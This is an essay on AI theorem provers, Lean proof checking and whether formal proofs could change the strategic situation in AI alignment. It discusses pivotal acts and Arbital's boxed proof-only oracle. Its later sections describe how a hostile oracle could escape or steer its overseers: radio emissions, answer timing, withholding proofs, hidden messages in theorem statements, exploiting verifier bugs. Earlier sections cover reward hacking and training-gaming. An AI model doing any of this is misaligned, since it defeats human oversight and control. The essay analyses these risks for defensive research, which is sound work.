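# Formal proof and AI alignment: whether proof checkers and theorem provers could change the strategic situation

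## Proofs, proof checkers and the alignment problem

A proof checker is a program that checks a mathematical proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step obeys fixed rules. Proof checkers have existed for decades, but for most of that time few people used them, because someone had to write out each step by hand, which could take months or years for a single published theorem. AI systems now do much of this work. By late 2026 they were producing hundreds of machine-checked proofs, including a few of statements that mathematicians had failed to settle for generations.

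A checked proof is about as reliable as human knowledge gets, so it is natural to hope that proofs could help make powerful AI systems safe. A more demanding question is whether proofs would change the strategic situation, meaning who can build dangerous AI, how soon, and what it would take to make it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, calls an action that greatly and lastingly improves this situation a pivotal act. Judging whether proofs would change the situation requires a careful understanding of what a proof checker does.

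### What the kernel checks

A proof in a mathematics journal is written for other mathematicians. It leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and occasionally one of the missing steps turns out to be wrong. A formal proof includes every step, starting from a short list of axioms and deriving each new line from earlier ones by one of a small set of rules. A typical rule lets the author infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q".

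Most current AI work on formal proof uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organisation, now maintains it. Contributors have built a shared library, Mathlib, which held more than 270,000 theorems by May 2026, as Lean's chief architect Leo de Moura reported in *Lean* (2026).

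Trust in Lean rests on its kernel, the small piece of code that checks proofs. Lean treats a statement as a type, which in programming is a label that specifies what kind of value may go somewhere, and it treats a proof as a value of that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. For example, the proof that Q holds if P holds and P implies Q is a function that takes a proof *p* of P and a function *f* from proofs of P to proofs of Q, and returns *f(p)*. The kernel works out the type of *f(p)*. Since *f* takes proofs of P and *p* is one, the result is a proof of Q, which matches the claim, so the kernel accepts it. If the function returned *p* instead, the result would have type P and the kernel would reject the proof. The kernel checks long proofs the same way, but in far more steps.

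Everything else sits outside the kernel, including the automation that fills in routine steps and any AI model that came up with the argument. These parts can be unreliable, because a wrong suggestion fails the kernel's check. A bug in the kernel itself is more serious. Lean's release notes (2026) record a July fix for a kernel bug that allowed a malicious program to get a false statement past the checker. Users reduce this risk by running several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages.

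Here is a small Lean theorem, adapted from an example in de Moura's talk, with the definition it needs.

```
def IsOdd (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, m = 2 * k + 1
theorem odd_square (m : Nat) : IsOdd m → IsOdd (m * m) := by
  intro ⟨k, h⟩; exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by subst h; ring⟩
```

The top line defines a natural number *m* as odd if *m* = 2*k* + 1 for some *k*. The next line states that the square of an odd number is odd. The proof takes the *k* for *m* and uses 2*k*² + 2*k* as the corresponding number for *m*², since (2*k* + 1)² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1. Mathlib's automated `ring` tactic confirms the algebra.

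When the kernel accepts this, it establishes that the statement follows from the definition and Lean's axioms for every natural number. The kernel doesn't check that `IsOdd` means "odd", because the name is only a label. If the author had mistakenly written *m* = 2*k* in the top line, the theorem would be about even numbers and would still have a proof.

Some mistakes in a formal statement are easier to notice than others. In the blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Xena, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for *n* of 3 or more. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound kernel will never accept a proof of it, so the author will presumably notice the mistake. If a statement is too weak, however,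 it can still be proved, so the mistake is easier to miss. Naskręcki (2026), in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, shows a theorem that supposedly expresses "every prime above 2 is odd" but carries the extra assumption that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is vacuously true, and Lean accepts a one-line proof.

### Hard to find, cheap to check

A theorem prover, today usually an AI model, searches for proofs. Its job is much harder than the checker's because it has to choose each step. If ten plausible moves are open at each stage of a fifty-step proof, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences to consider, while the checker only has to check the fifty steps it receives. In the loop that Naskręcki describes, the model proposes a step, Lean returns either an error or the goals that remain, and a search procedure decides what to try next. Developers also train provers by rewarding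 proofs that Lean accepts. This requires no human grader, which is probably a large part of why provers have improved so fast.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how much more work it can take to find a proof than to check it. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function takes the value zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and it came as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. In Andrew Sutherland's log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one independent checker accepted the exported proof after 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another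 after 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80. Nobody had to read the proof, but the faster check needs around 50 gigabytes of memory. When Buzzard tried to compile a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic, his own computer ran out of memory and the company had to lend him a larger one.

People did have to read the statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day after its release, on the grounds that the statement was correct, the code compiled, the code proved that exact statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and takes about two lines on top of the library's definitions. Confidence in the theorem does not depend on anyone fully understanding the proof, and in early December International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted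 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's observation that no human yet did.

### What AI provers could do by the end of 2026

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was silver-medal level, a good result for an AI prover at the time. One of the four was a problem that only 5 of 609 human contestants had solved.

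PutnamBench is a set of problems in Lean from a North American undergraduate competition. Naskręcki reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of 658 problems (about 7%) in April 2025, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 in August, and Aleph-Prover solved 668 of 672 (above 99%) in January 2026. The problems have known solutions and the benchmark supplies the Lean statements, so a high score shows skill at search but is little evidence of whether a model can write a faithful statement of its own.

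Open research problems were a harder test, and at first the success rate was low. In May 2026 Chaudhuri and colleagues tried an AI agent on 353 unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). The agent resolved 9 of them, for a few hundred dollars per problem, and Lean checked every proof. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. In August OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing questions in fields from group theory to cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. The company's model afterwards wrote a Lean proof for each.

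The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The problems had resisted specialists, and the manuscripts claim progress on 372 of them, or about 9%.

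Only some of this work is machine-checked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results are formalised in Lean. In the Xena post, Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code, but adds that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. This leaves roughly 250 main results with a Lean statement, and in mid-November Buzzard noted that for many of the papers nobody had yet run all the tests he recommends. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). All three lacked Lean code, and the cause was a wrong sign. Three papers is a small sample, but a proof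 checker's kernel catches this kind of error, which a tired referee may miss.

Translating proofs into Lean, once the slow part, has also become faster with autoformalisation, which means doing the translation by machine. According to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, the start-up Math, Inc. gave its system Gauss a paper on the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions "and nothing else", in a co-founder's words, and got back about 120,000 lines of Lean that have since passed verification. OpenAI's models finished a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves concentrate, on 18 October and had it in Lean the next day, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). The Lean version does not always match the original proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports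 that OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, came with a Lean proof that a Cambridge team found to differ from the argument in the paper. The team's leader still expects the Lean version to be a genuine solution.

### Programs and their specifications

Theorems can be about programs as well as numbers. A specification is a formal statement of what a system must or must not do, and formal verification means proving that a program, circuit or model meets its specification. Take a function that returns the larger of two numbers:

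```
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat := if a < b then b else a
```

A reasonable specification is that, for all *a* and *b*, the result is at least *a*, at least *b*, and equal to one of them. The proof has two cases. If *a* < *b*, the function returns *b*, which is greater than *a*. Otherwise it returns *a*, which is at least *b*. These cases cover every possible pair of numbers, whereas a tester could try a million pairs and still miss one that fails.

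Engineers use proof checkers on real software. De Moura describes how Jonathan Protzenko of Google used Lean to verify a step in an image decoder where the program reads from an array without first checking the position. The proof shows that the position is always inside the array, so skipping the check is safe.

Suppose an engineer wants a verified sorting function and specifies that, for every input list, the numbers in the output appear in ascending order. A theorem prover asked for a function and a proof could return the following.

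```
def sort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []
```

Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order. A function that discards its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof of that. But the engineer wanted the same numbers back. This is an example of the specification gap, the difference between a formal statement and what its authors meant or what is needed in practice. The usual repair is to also require that the output contain exactly the elements of the input, each as many times as before. Even then, the specification sets no limit on running time, so a function too slow to be useful could still satisfy it.

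Experts run into the gap too. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the Yang–Mills prize problem excludes that form unless the solver also proves further properties. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, and its objection is to what OpenAI claimed, so it could hold even if every step of the proof is correct.

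Human readers of formal proofs now put their effort into checking the definitions. To know that the start-up Axiom's machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups (the building blocks of all finite groups) proves the intended theorem, somebody has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. In mathematics, the reader at least has an agreed definition in the literature to compare against.

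### The alignment problem

The alignment problem is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people want, including when the systems are more capable than their overseers and nobody can review each action. Most of what people want from an AI system has no agreed definition to compare the system's behavior with. The problem has two parts, and proofs bear on them differently.

One part of the alignment problem is choosing the objective. Developers train a modern AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting its internal numbers to raise the score. The score stands in for what they want, but a system can score well without doing what they want, just as a program can output a list in ascending order without having sorted its input. If developers score an assistant by how highly users rate its answers, flattery may score better than an unwelcome truth. A more capable system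 will find more ways to score well without doing what its developers want, possibly including some they never imagined. This is the specification gap again, except that nobody knows what the missing condition is.

The other part, inner alignment, is whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on or some other goal that also did well in training. Suppose developers train a robot to reach the exit of a maze, and in every training maze the exit has a green sign above it. A robot that heads for exits and a robot that heads for green signs earn identical scores, so training does not favor either one. The two behave differently only when a green sign is placed somewhere else. The worry is more serious with a far more capable system, because a system with a goal of its own might behave well in training in order to keep that goal.

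The objective in the maze example is correct, but proving this would not show developers which robot they had built. They could prove in Lean that any agent that maximises the score reaches the exit of every maze, and the theorem would be true of both robots in training. To find out which one they had, they would need a theorem about the trained network itself, which in a large system consists of billions of numbers, with no line that specifies a goal.

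## What would count as a strategic advance

Most useful work doesn't change the strategic situation, because it doesn't affect who can build dangerous AI, how soon they can build it, or how hard it would be to make it safe. The proof about the image decoder is useful because it rules out one way to attack a computer, but it didn't change which companies were building AI, what systems they were building, or their schedules.

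The proof might still matter indirectly. Safer software could make an AI model harder to steal, which could keep the model away from a careless group. But thousands of other things also affect software security, so any one proof contributes only a little. People who work on AI risk disagree about how much credit such a small contribution deserves, and much of what they think about formal proof depends on this.

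### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky gives such contributions very little credit. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote most of the alignment material, reserves the term for actions that make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The time scale reflects the view that a superintelligence would probably settle the long-run future, for better or worse, so what matters is which kind arrives first.

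The entry compares AI development to dealing a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary AI systems, such as chess programs, which don't stop the deal however impressive they are. A few are aces, which represent superintelligences. The deal ends when an ace turns up, either red (a good outcome) or black (a catastrophe). A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal", and one that slowed the dealing by 1% wouldn't be pivotal either.

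An act can be pivotal without ending the danger. In one of Arbital's examples, developers use a limited AI to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but each would get about 27 years of thinking time per calendar day. Without the scan, the only researchers would be people working in a hurry. That difference could plausibly decide the outcome by itself. Arbital's main example of an advance that falls short is a machine that can output only checked proofs. It would advance mathematics, which helps alignment research, but mathematical progress depends on so many other things that the machine would probably shift the odds very little.

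The definition is deliberately strict. Suppose a funder worried about extinction offers grants for AI safety. An applicant who wants to write about driverless lorries and unemployment could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step may be true. But if arguments this indirect were enough, almost any project would qualify, and researchers would drift towards papers they already know how to write. Arbital concedes that the rule would be unnecessary if people could reliably quantify how each project affects humanity's chances.

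Some people still use "pivotal act" too broadly. According to the forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term caught on after conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers were released in 2021, and most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. Others use it too narrowly, to mean only forcibly shutting down every rival AI project, although the example of the fifty scanned researchers doesn't involve shutting anything down.

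The case for formal proof as a strategic advance can easily be stretched. Mathematicians and programmers enjoy the work, companies already pay for it, and a proof either checks or doesn't, so a researcher can be fairly sure of having something to show at the end. The work may still be important, but showing that proofs are relevant to safety isn't enough to establish that they would be a strategic advance.

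### Less drastic standards

Yudkowsky's strict definition excludes some valuable advances. Taking one percentage point off the risk of extinction isn't pivotal by his definition, but with about eight billion people alive, it would save 80 million lives in expectation, before counting anyone born later.

Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, described a less dramatic goal in the discussion thread *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022). Researchers find a way to align AI systems that takes few resources compared with making the systems capable, and everyone uses it, with regulation to bring in any holdouts. Shah expected Yudkowsky to answer that this *would* be a pivotal act, but that such a method won't arrive before we all die. The two seem to agree fairly well on what success would look like, but they disagree about how hard alignment is and perhaps about whether people would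 be sensible enough to adopt the method.

They may also disagree about how many stragglers the world could survive. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked in the same thread what would happen if nearly everybody ran aligned AI but one secret military laboratory built an unaligned system by accident. One commenter cited experiments with the board game Hex, in which an AI player needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two games in three. If conflict between AI systems worked like that, a rogue with 1% of the world's computing power would win about 1% of the time. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered that physics favours the attacker, since nobody can build a shield that withstands the strongest shield-destroying technology. Hex is weak evidence about a conflict in which one side could cause mass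 destruction, because the game has no equivalent move.

By Shah's standard, a formal tool should be judged mainly by how it changes the resources needed for alignment. A prover that let an ordinary company verify in a week what used to take specialists a year would be valuable even if it never proved anything that people couldn't. Regulators might benefit too, since a developer could give them a certificate that any computer can check.

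Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks the search for a single decisive act is a mistake. In his view, aligned AI systems could greatly reduce the risk through many contributions, such as better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the danger, none of which has to be decisive. If the risk starts at 20% and ten measures each remove a tenth of what remains, it falls to about 7%, though no measure removes more than two percentage points.

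This arithmetic works only if every measure removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If most of the danger comes from one problem, such as nobody being able to control which goal a trained system ends up with, nine measures aimed at other problems will hardly reduce the total. Yudkowsky thinks we are in roughly that position. If he is right, proofs about ordinary software are probably among the measures that would make little difference.

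Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that humanity may need a large change of course, but he doesn't want a single institution to plan on making it alone. Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. Critch argues that if a laboratory intended to do that, its frightened rivals would hurry to act first. The laboratory would also have to employ people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its chief executive might reasonably wonder what else those people would do. Critch prefers what he calls a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each make part of the change. His example is a much more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that shut down any hardware running rogue AI.

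Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would control the emitters, and what would happen to a country that refused to let anyone monitor its computers. Another commenter on Critch's post wondered whether every practical route to a pivotal outcome includes something politically unthinkable. These are good objections to the emitters, but they don't address Critch's main worry, which is how openly intending to act alone affects the race between laboratories.

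Theorems look better from Critch's point of view than from Yudkowsky's. Publishing a theorem threatens nobody, and laboratories that distrust each other can each check the proof on their own machines. A theorem could therefore be useful in a process with many participants, though the participants would still have to agree on how to act on it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an engineer who has worked at Anthropic and is sceptical of formal verification for advanced AI, favours a portfolio of methods. In a portfolio, a formal tool competes with testing and monitoring for the same people and money. It might be worth including partly because it fails differently from testing. It misses requirements that nobody wrote down but can cover inputs that no tester tried, so using both will probably catch more errors than doubling the effort on either one.

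### Five conditions for a theorem

Arbital leaves the door open to formal proof. If some reader thought of a spectacularly clever use for a proof-only machine, one that put the world on a direct path to safety, then MIRI would reclassify the machine as a high priority. It's worth asking what such a use would have to be like. Nobody in the debate gives a list of requirements, so the following is a reconstruction from their arguments. A theorem would be a strategic advance if:

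1. people can state it formally now;
2. its proof is out of human reach but within a machine's;
3. a bare proof, which no human understands, is enough to act on;
4. the act changes the strategic situation; and
5. developers can build the prover in time, and more safely than the systems it should guard against.

A proof checker needs a formal statement to check against, so a prover can't help now with a theorem that researchers hope to formulate in ten years.

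A prover makes the difference only if human mathematicians couldn't find the proof themselves. If they could, somebody could hire them to do it today. A machine is less certain to find the proof than recent results suggest. OpenAI's model reportedly made progress on fewer than one in ten of its research problems. That is remarkable for mathematics, where any solved problem is welcome, but someone who needs one particular theorem can't substitute another. The statement might also be false, in which case no machine will find a proof.

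It can be hard to act on a proof that comes without an explanation. The entry *Pivotal act* on Issa Rice's wiki lists dramatic progress in proving theorems, without any explanation for humans, as something that is not a pivotal act, because it's unclear how it would lead to one. Alignment researchers would often want the ideas in a proof more than the fact that the theorem is true, and millions of lines of Lean convey ideas poorly.

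Theorems that something exists are a partial exception. The Lean proof that odd numbers have odd squares works by producing the number 2*k*² + 2*k*. Similarly, a proof that there is an algorithm with a desirable property might contain the algorithm, and an engineer could run it without following the argument. This isn't guaranteed, because Lean also accepts existence proofs that give no way of finding the thing.

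The act has to matter, but the results that matter most tend to be harder to state formally. Mathematicians can state exactly where a function equals zero, and programmers can do the same for the claim that an array access stays in bounds. It would be far more useful to have a theorem that a certain cheap training method always produces a system that lets people shut it down. If every laboratory could afford the method, Shah's goal would be close. But stating this theorem would require a definition of "lets people shut it down" that holds up for a system smarter than whoever wrote it, and researchers have no agreed way to write one.

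There is a similar tension between making a prover powerful enough to matter and keeping it safe. Yudkowsky argues that no weak AI could stop every other dangerous project, and writes, in a passage that Critch's post quotes with approval, that "nothing which can do that is passively safe in virtue of its weakness". A theorem prover is a natural candidate for an exception, because it could be superhuman at one narrow job and nobody would have to trust its output without checking it. Arbital treats a similar question as central to the design of limited AI, namely whether there is a pivotal act such that an AI that could do it, but not certain other things, would be much safer to build. One participant in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread thought that Yudkowsky would want researchers to switch to a much weaker capability if it were enough. A prover's narrowness therefore counts in its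 favour, provided that somebody can say which theorem it should prove.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Years before anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis, Arbital listed proving it, along with curing cancer, as an achievement that wouldn't resolve the alignment problem. Now that there is a proof, we can look at what happened.

The hypothesis easily meets the requirement for a formal statement, since Mathlib already contained one. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof in 167 years, which suggests that it was out of human reach. The hypothesis still seems to pass, although people might have found a proof eventually, and Alpöge's work with Claude makes this an imperfect example of what a machine can do alone.

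A bare proof turns out to be enough for quite a lot. For decades, mathematicians have proved theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop the "if". In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that the hypothesis implies

|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* · log *x* / (8π)  for all *x* ≥ 2657.

Here π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, li(*x*) is a standard estimate of that number that a computer can calculate quickly, log is the natural logarithm, and the π on the right is the constant 3.14159... For *x* = 10⁴⁰ the estimate is about 1.1 × 10³⁸, and the inequality guarantees that the true count is within 4 × 10²⁰ of it, so the estimate is accurate to roughly 17 significant figures. Anyone can use the inequality without reading the proof.

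A better estimate of the number of primes doesn't give anyone a way to change the strategic situation, and neither would a harder theorem of the same kind. Developers can't use it to find out what goal a trained network has, and it doesn't make alignment easier or slow anyone down.

The proof might lead governments to regulate AI by showing them what it can do. In that case, the cause would be the AI's demonstrated ability, and a proof of any equally famous conjecture would have had the same effect, whatever its content.

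The remaining condition concerns the prover. Claude arrived in time, in that nobody had yet built a superintelligence. It's harder to argue that Claude was safer to build than the systems people worry about, because it is a general-purpose model that happens to be good at proofs. Lean removes the need to trust it about the mathematics, but doesn't limit what else such a model might do. This hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, because no one was going to use the theorem to guard against anything, but it would matter a great deal for a theorem that met the other four conditions.

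### What the incremental standards relax

Someone who prefers one of the less drastic standards doesn't need a theorem to meet all five conditions.

| Standard | What a formal tool has to do | Conditions it relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: pivotal act | Greatly improve the odds by itself | None |
| Shah: cheap method for everyone | Lower the cost of alignment, or make compliance easy to check | The proof can be within human reach, and the tool can be one part of the method |
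| Christiano: many reductions in risk | Remove some of the risk | The act can be small, the proof can be within human reach, and it can help by teaching people something |
| Critch: pivotal process | Supply part of a large change | Many institutions can share the act |
| Hatfield-Dodds: portfolio | Do more good than the same effort spent on other methods | The act can be small, and the proof can be within human reach |

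Judging work as part of a portfolio, rather than as a pivotal act, loosens the requirement to change the strategic situation more than any other, and this makes a large difference to the verdict. A verified decoder counts for almost nothing as a pivotal act, but it is a respectable part of a portfolio if the proof took little effort. Proving the Riemann hypothesis does badly by either standard. The proof may eventually help some line of alignment research, but it would be hard to name one, and there are surely better ways to use six weeks of a frontier model's time to reduce risk.

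A tool could count as a strategic advance even if people could eventually find the same proofs without it. If alignment researchers have only a few years, a tool that turns a year of proving into an afternoon could give them results they would otherwise get too late. But it would have to speed up the part of the work that was holding them back. A researcher who spends most of the year deciding what to prove won't finish much sooner from faster proofs.

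The safety of the prover is also less of an obstacle to meeting the incremental standards. Companies are already building powerful provers, mostly as a by-product of building general models, so using one for alignment adds little danger. The comparison with a safer, purpose-built prover matters again if someone proposes obtaining a particular proof by building a stronger system than would otherwise exist.

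Under any of these standards, someone must write a formal statement before a proof checker can check anything. Christiano or Hatfield-Dodds could still count a better definition of some safety property as progress, even before anyone proved a theorem with it.

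## A machine that can output only checked proofs

Arbital's proof-only machine comes from an argument between two fictional characters, Alice and Bob, about how people could safely use an AI far more intelligent than they are. Alice keeps adding restrictions until the AI can only prove theorems that people picked in advance, and nobody is allowed to see the proofs. Bob concedes that this might be safe, but he can't see what anyone would do with it.

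The argument appears in Arbital's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all of mathematics. Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue with unnamed co-authors. It is undated, but a 2022 forum post cites it. The second half is rough notes under the heading "Work in progress", where some of the points made by Bob, one of the speakers, are only a few words long.

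### Down to a single bit

Alice first proposes an oracle. Bob objects that its safety depends on its developers giving it the goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, which is hard to define formally. He also objects that an oracle is less useful than a genie, Arbital's word for an AI that carries out orders in the world. A working genie might stop anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence, and Bob says that giving up that chance for an oracle that was only 0.01% safer would be a bad trade. People could ask the oracle to write the code for a genie, but then they would have to trust the code.

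Alice thinks the gain in safety is much larger than that. She imagines the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link to Earth. Bob points out that the electronics also give off radio waves, which a clever enough program might learn to control. Alice then puts the AI inside three nested simulations and tells it nothing about the hardware.

*Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper on oracle AI, concludes that an oracle may be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. One obvious remaining danger is that it could manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice suggests not telling the AI that humans exist. Bob replies that it could work out a great deal from its own code. Alice then limits each answer to a few bits. Bob objects that the AI could also send information by choosing when to answer, so she fixes the timing.

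Bob wonders what use a few bits of output would be. Alice would ask the AI which of two policies is more likely to get the world safely through the development of AI. The answer takes one bit, but nobody can check it. An AI with bad goals could name whichever policy leads to the future it prefers, perhaps one in which people build another AI that will look after its interests. Alice doubts that an AI could cooperate with one that doesn't exist yet. Bob says it could and that this has been proven, though the notes don't give the proof.

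In Alice's last proposal, the AI may only submit proofs, in ZF, of theorems that people chose beforehand. The proofs go into a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1. Thermite then destroys the verifier, presumably so that nobody can recover the proof. Bob agrees that the complete system "might actually work", but says it is now useless.

### What the machine can still control

The question about policies and the question about a theorem both get a one-bit answer, but the machine has much less control over the answer about the theorem. If the theorem has no proof, a sound verifier outputs 0 whatever the machine sends. If the machine finds a proof, it can submit or withhold it. People can therefore trust a 1 completely, while a 0 might mean that the theorem is false, that it is too hard, or that the machine is withholding the proof.

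They can plan around this by writing down, before they switch the machine on, what they will do if they get a 1 or a 0. If the plan for a 0 is to carry on as before, a hostile machine can waste their money but can't push them into anything they hadn't already considered.

A long series of questions gives the machine more freedom. If people ask it to prove 20 theorems and it can prove 12, it can produce any of 2¹² = 4,096 patterns of answers by choosing which proofs to withhold. If people choose each question based on earlier answers, the machine might steer them towards a plan that suits it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, the 2022 post that cites the dialogue, calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. It suggests fixing the questions in advance, including what to ask after each possible answer, and replacing any AI that seems to be holding back. Holding back would be difficult to detect,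 though, because someone would have to judge how hard a theorem is for a machine much better at mathematics than they are.

The argument also depends on the verifier having no bugs. Even a prover with no hostile aims might learn to exploit a bug, because training rewards anything the verifier accepts, and a hostile machine would have a stronger reason to look for one. Lean's developers fixed one such bug in its kernel in July 2026.

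A single bit, whether a theorem has been proved, can answer practical questions. In a comment on the Arbital page, a reader points out that the box is equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that decides whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The formula "*x* or *y*, but not both", for example, is satisfied by making *x* true and *y* false. Because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, a computer can turn "this theorem has a proof of at most a million symbols" into such a formula. Questions about formulas can also be turned into theorems, so an engineer could ask the box whether any circuit with at most 500 components does a certain job.

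The engineer would probably want the circuit as well, and can get it by asking more questions. The engineer writes each possible design as a string of 0s and 1s, asks whether some valid design starts with 0, then asks about the next digit, and so on. A design of 1,000 digits takes about 1,000 questions.

The machine can choose the design by withholding proofs. Suppose the only valid designs are 010 and 110. If the machine proves that a valid design starts with 0, the engineer ends up with 010. If it withholds that proof, the engineer concludes that no valid design starts with 0, tries 1, and ends up with 110. If a billion designs meet the specification, the machine can pick any of them, which amounts to sending about 30 bits of its own choosing. It could pick a design with a flaw that the specification doesn't rule out.

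*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* closes this gap by requiring the machine to prove the "no" answers too. The engineer then gets either the valid design that comes first in numerical order or nothing. An ordinary proof that no valid design starts with 0 might be far too long to write down, since it might have to rule out every candidate separately. The post therefore relies on interactive proofs, in which the verifier asks the prover partly random questions that will almost certainly expose a false claim. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that this method can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take extremely long. The post leaves open how much extra work this would take for the prover.

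With these additions, the box could in principle produce programs, circuits and other designs, and the machine could influence them only by refusing to help. But people would still have to specify what they want, which is the main obstacle according to the post.

### Letting the machine suggest theorems

Bob objects that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alice's example, would help mathematics without saving anybody. He adds that alignment researchers at MIRI spend most of their time thinking up theorems, so a machine that only proves them would advance the field by perhaps a month. Alice asks whether the machine could also suggest theorems. It might, for instance, outline a tiling agent, an AI that can build successors with the same goals and has good grounds for trusting them.

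Bob is now much more worried, because a theorem's statement can carry a message. A 200-character statement in a 64-character alphabet contains 1,200 bits, whereas only one bit left the box before. Most strings of that length are nonsense, but a vast number are true theorems. The verifier accepts any of them, so it ensures that the output is true but doesn't stop the machine from choosing which true statements people see.

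If the machine outlines a design for an AI and proves that such an AI never changes its successors' goals, the theorem could be correct and the design could still have a fatal weakness that the theorem doesn't cover. One of Bob's examples is Pascal's mugging, in which an agent gives in to anyone who makes an enormous promise or threat, because the size of the stakes outweighs the tiny probability that it will be carried out. An AI with this weakness might behave well for years, until somebody who knew about it made the right threat. The machine couldn't plant such a weakness when people chose the theorem, because they weren't asking it what to build.

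Mathematicians now use AI provers with far fewer restrictions than Alice had in mind. People chose the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, but Alpöge read Claude's ideas, replied to them and then released the whole proof. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that by 2 December other people had cut the proof's 17 million lines to 300,000, or to 76,000 with extreme compression.

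There is no reason to think that Claude hid anything in those lines, but they show what Alice's thermite would destroy. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, complained that the object of mathematics is to ask why and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. He could at least study the proof, whereas from Alice's box he would have learned only that one exists, which most number theorists already assumed.

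### Yudkowsky's conditional

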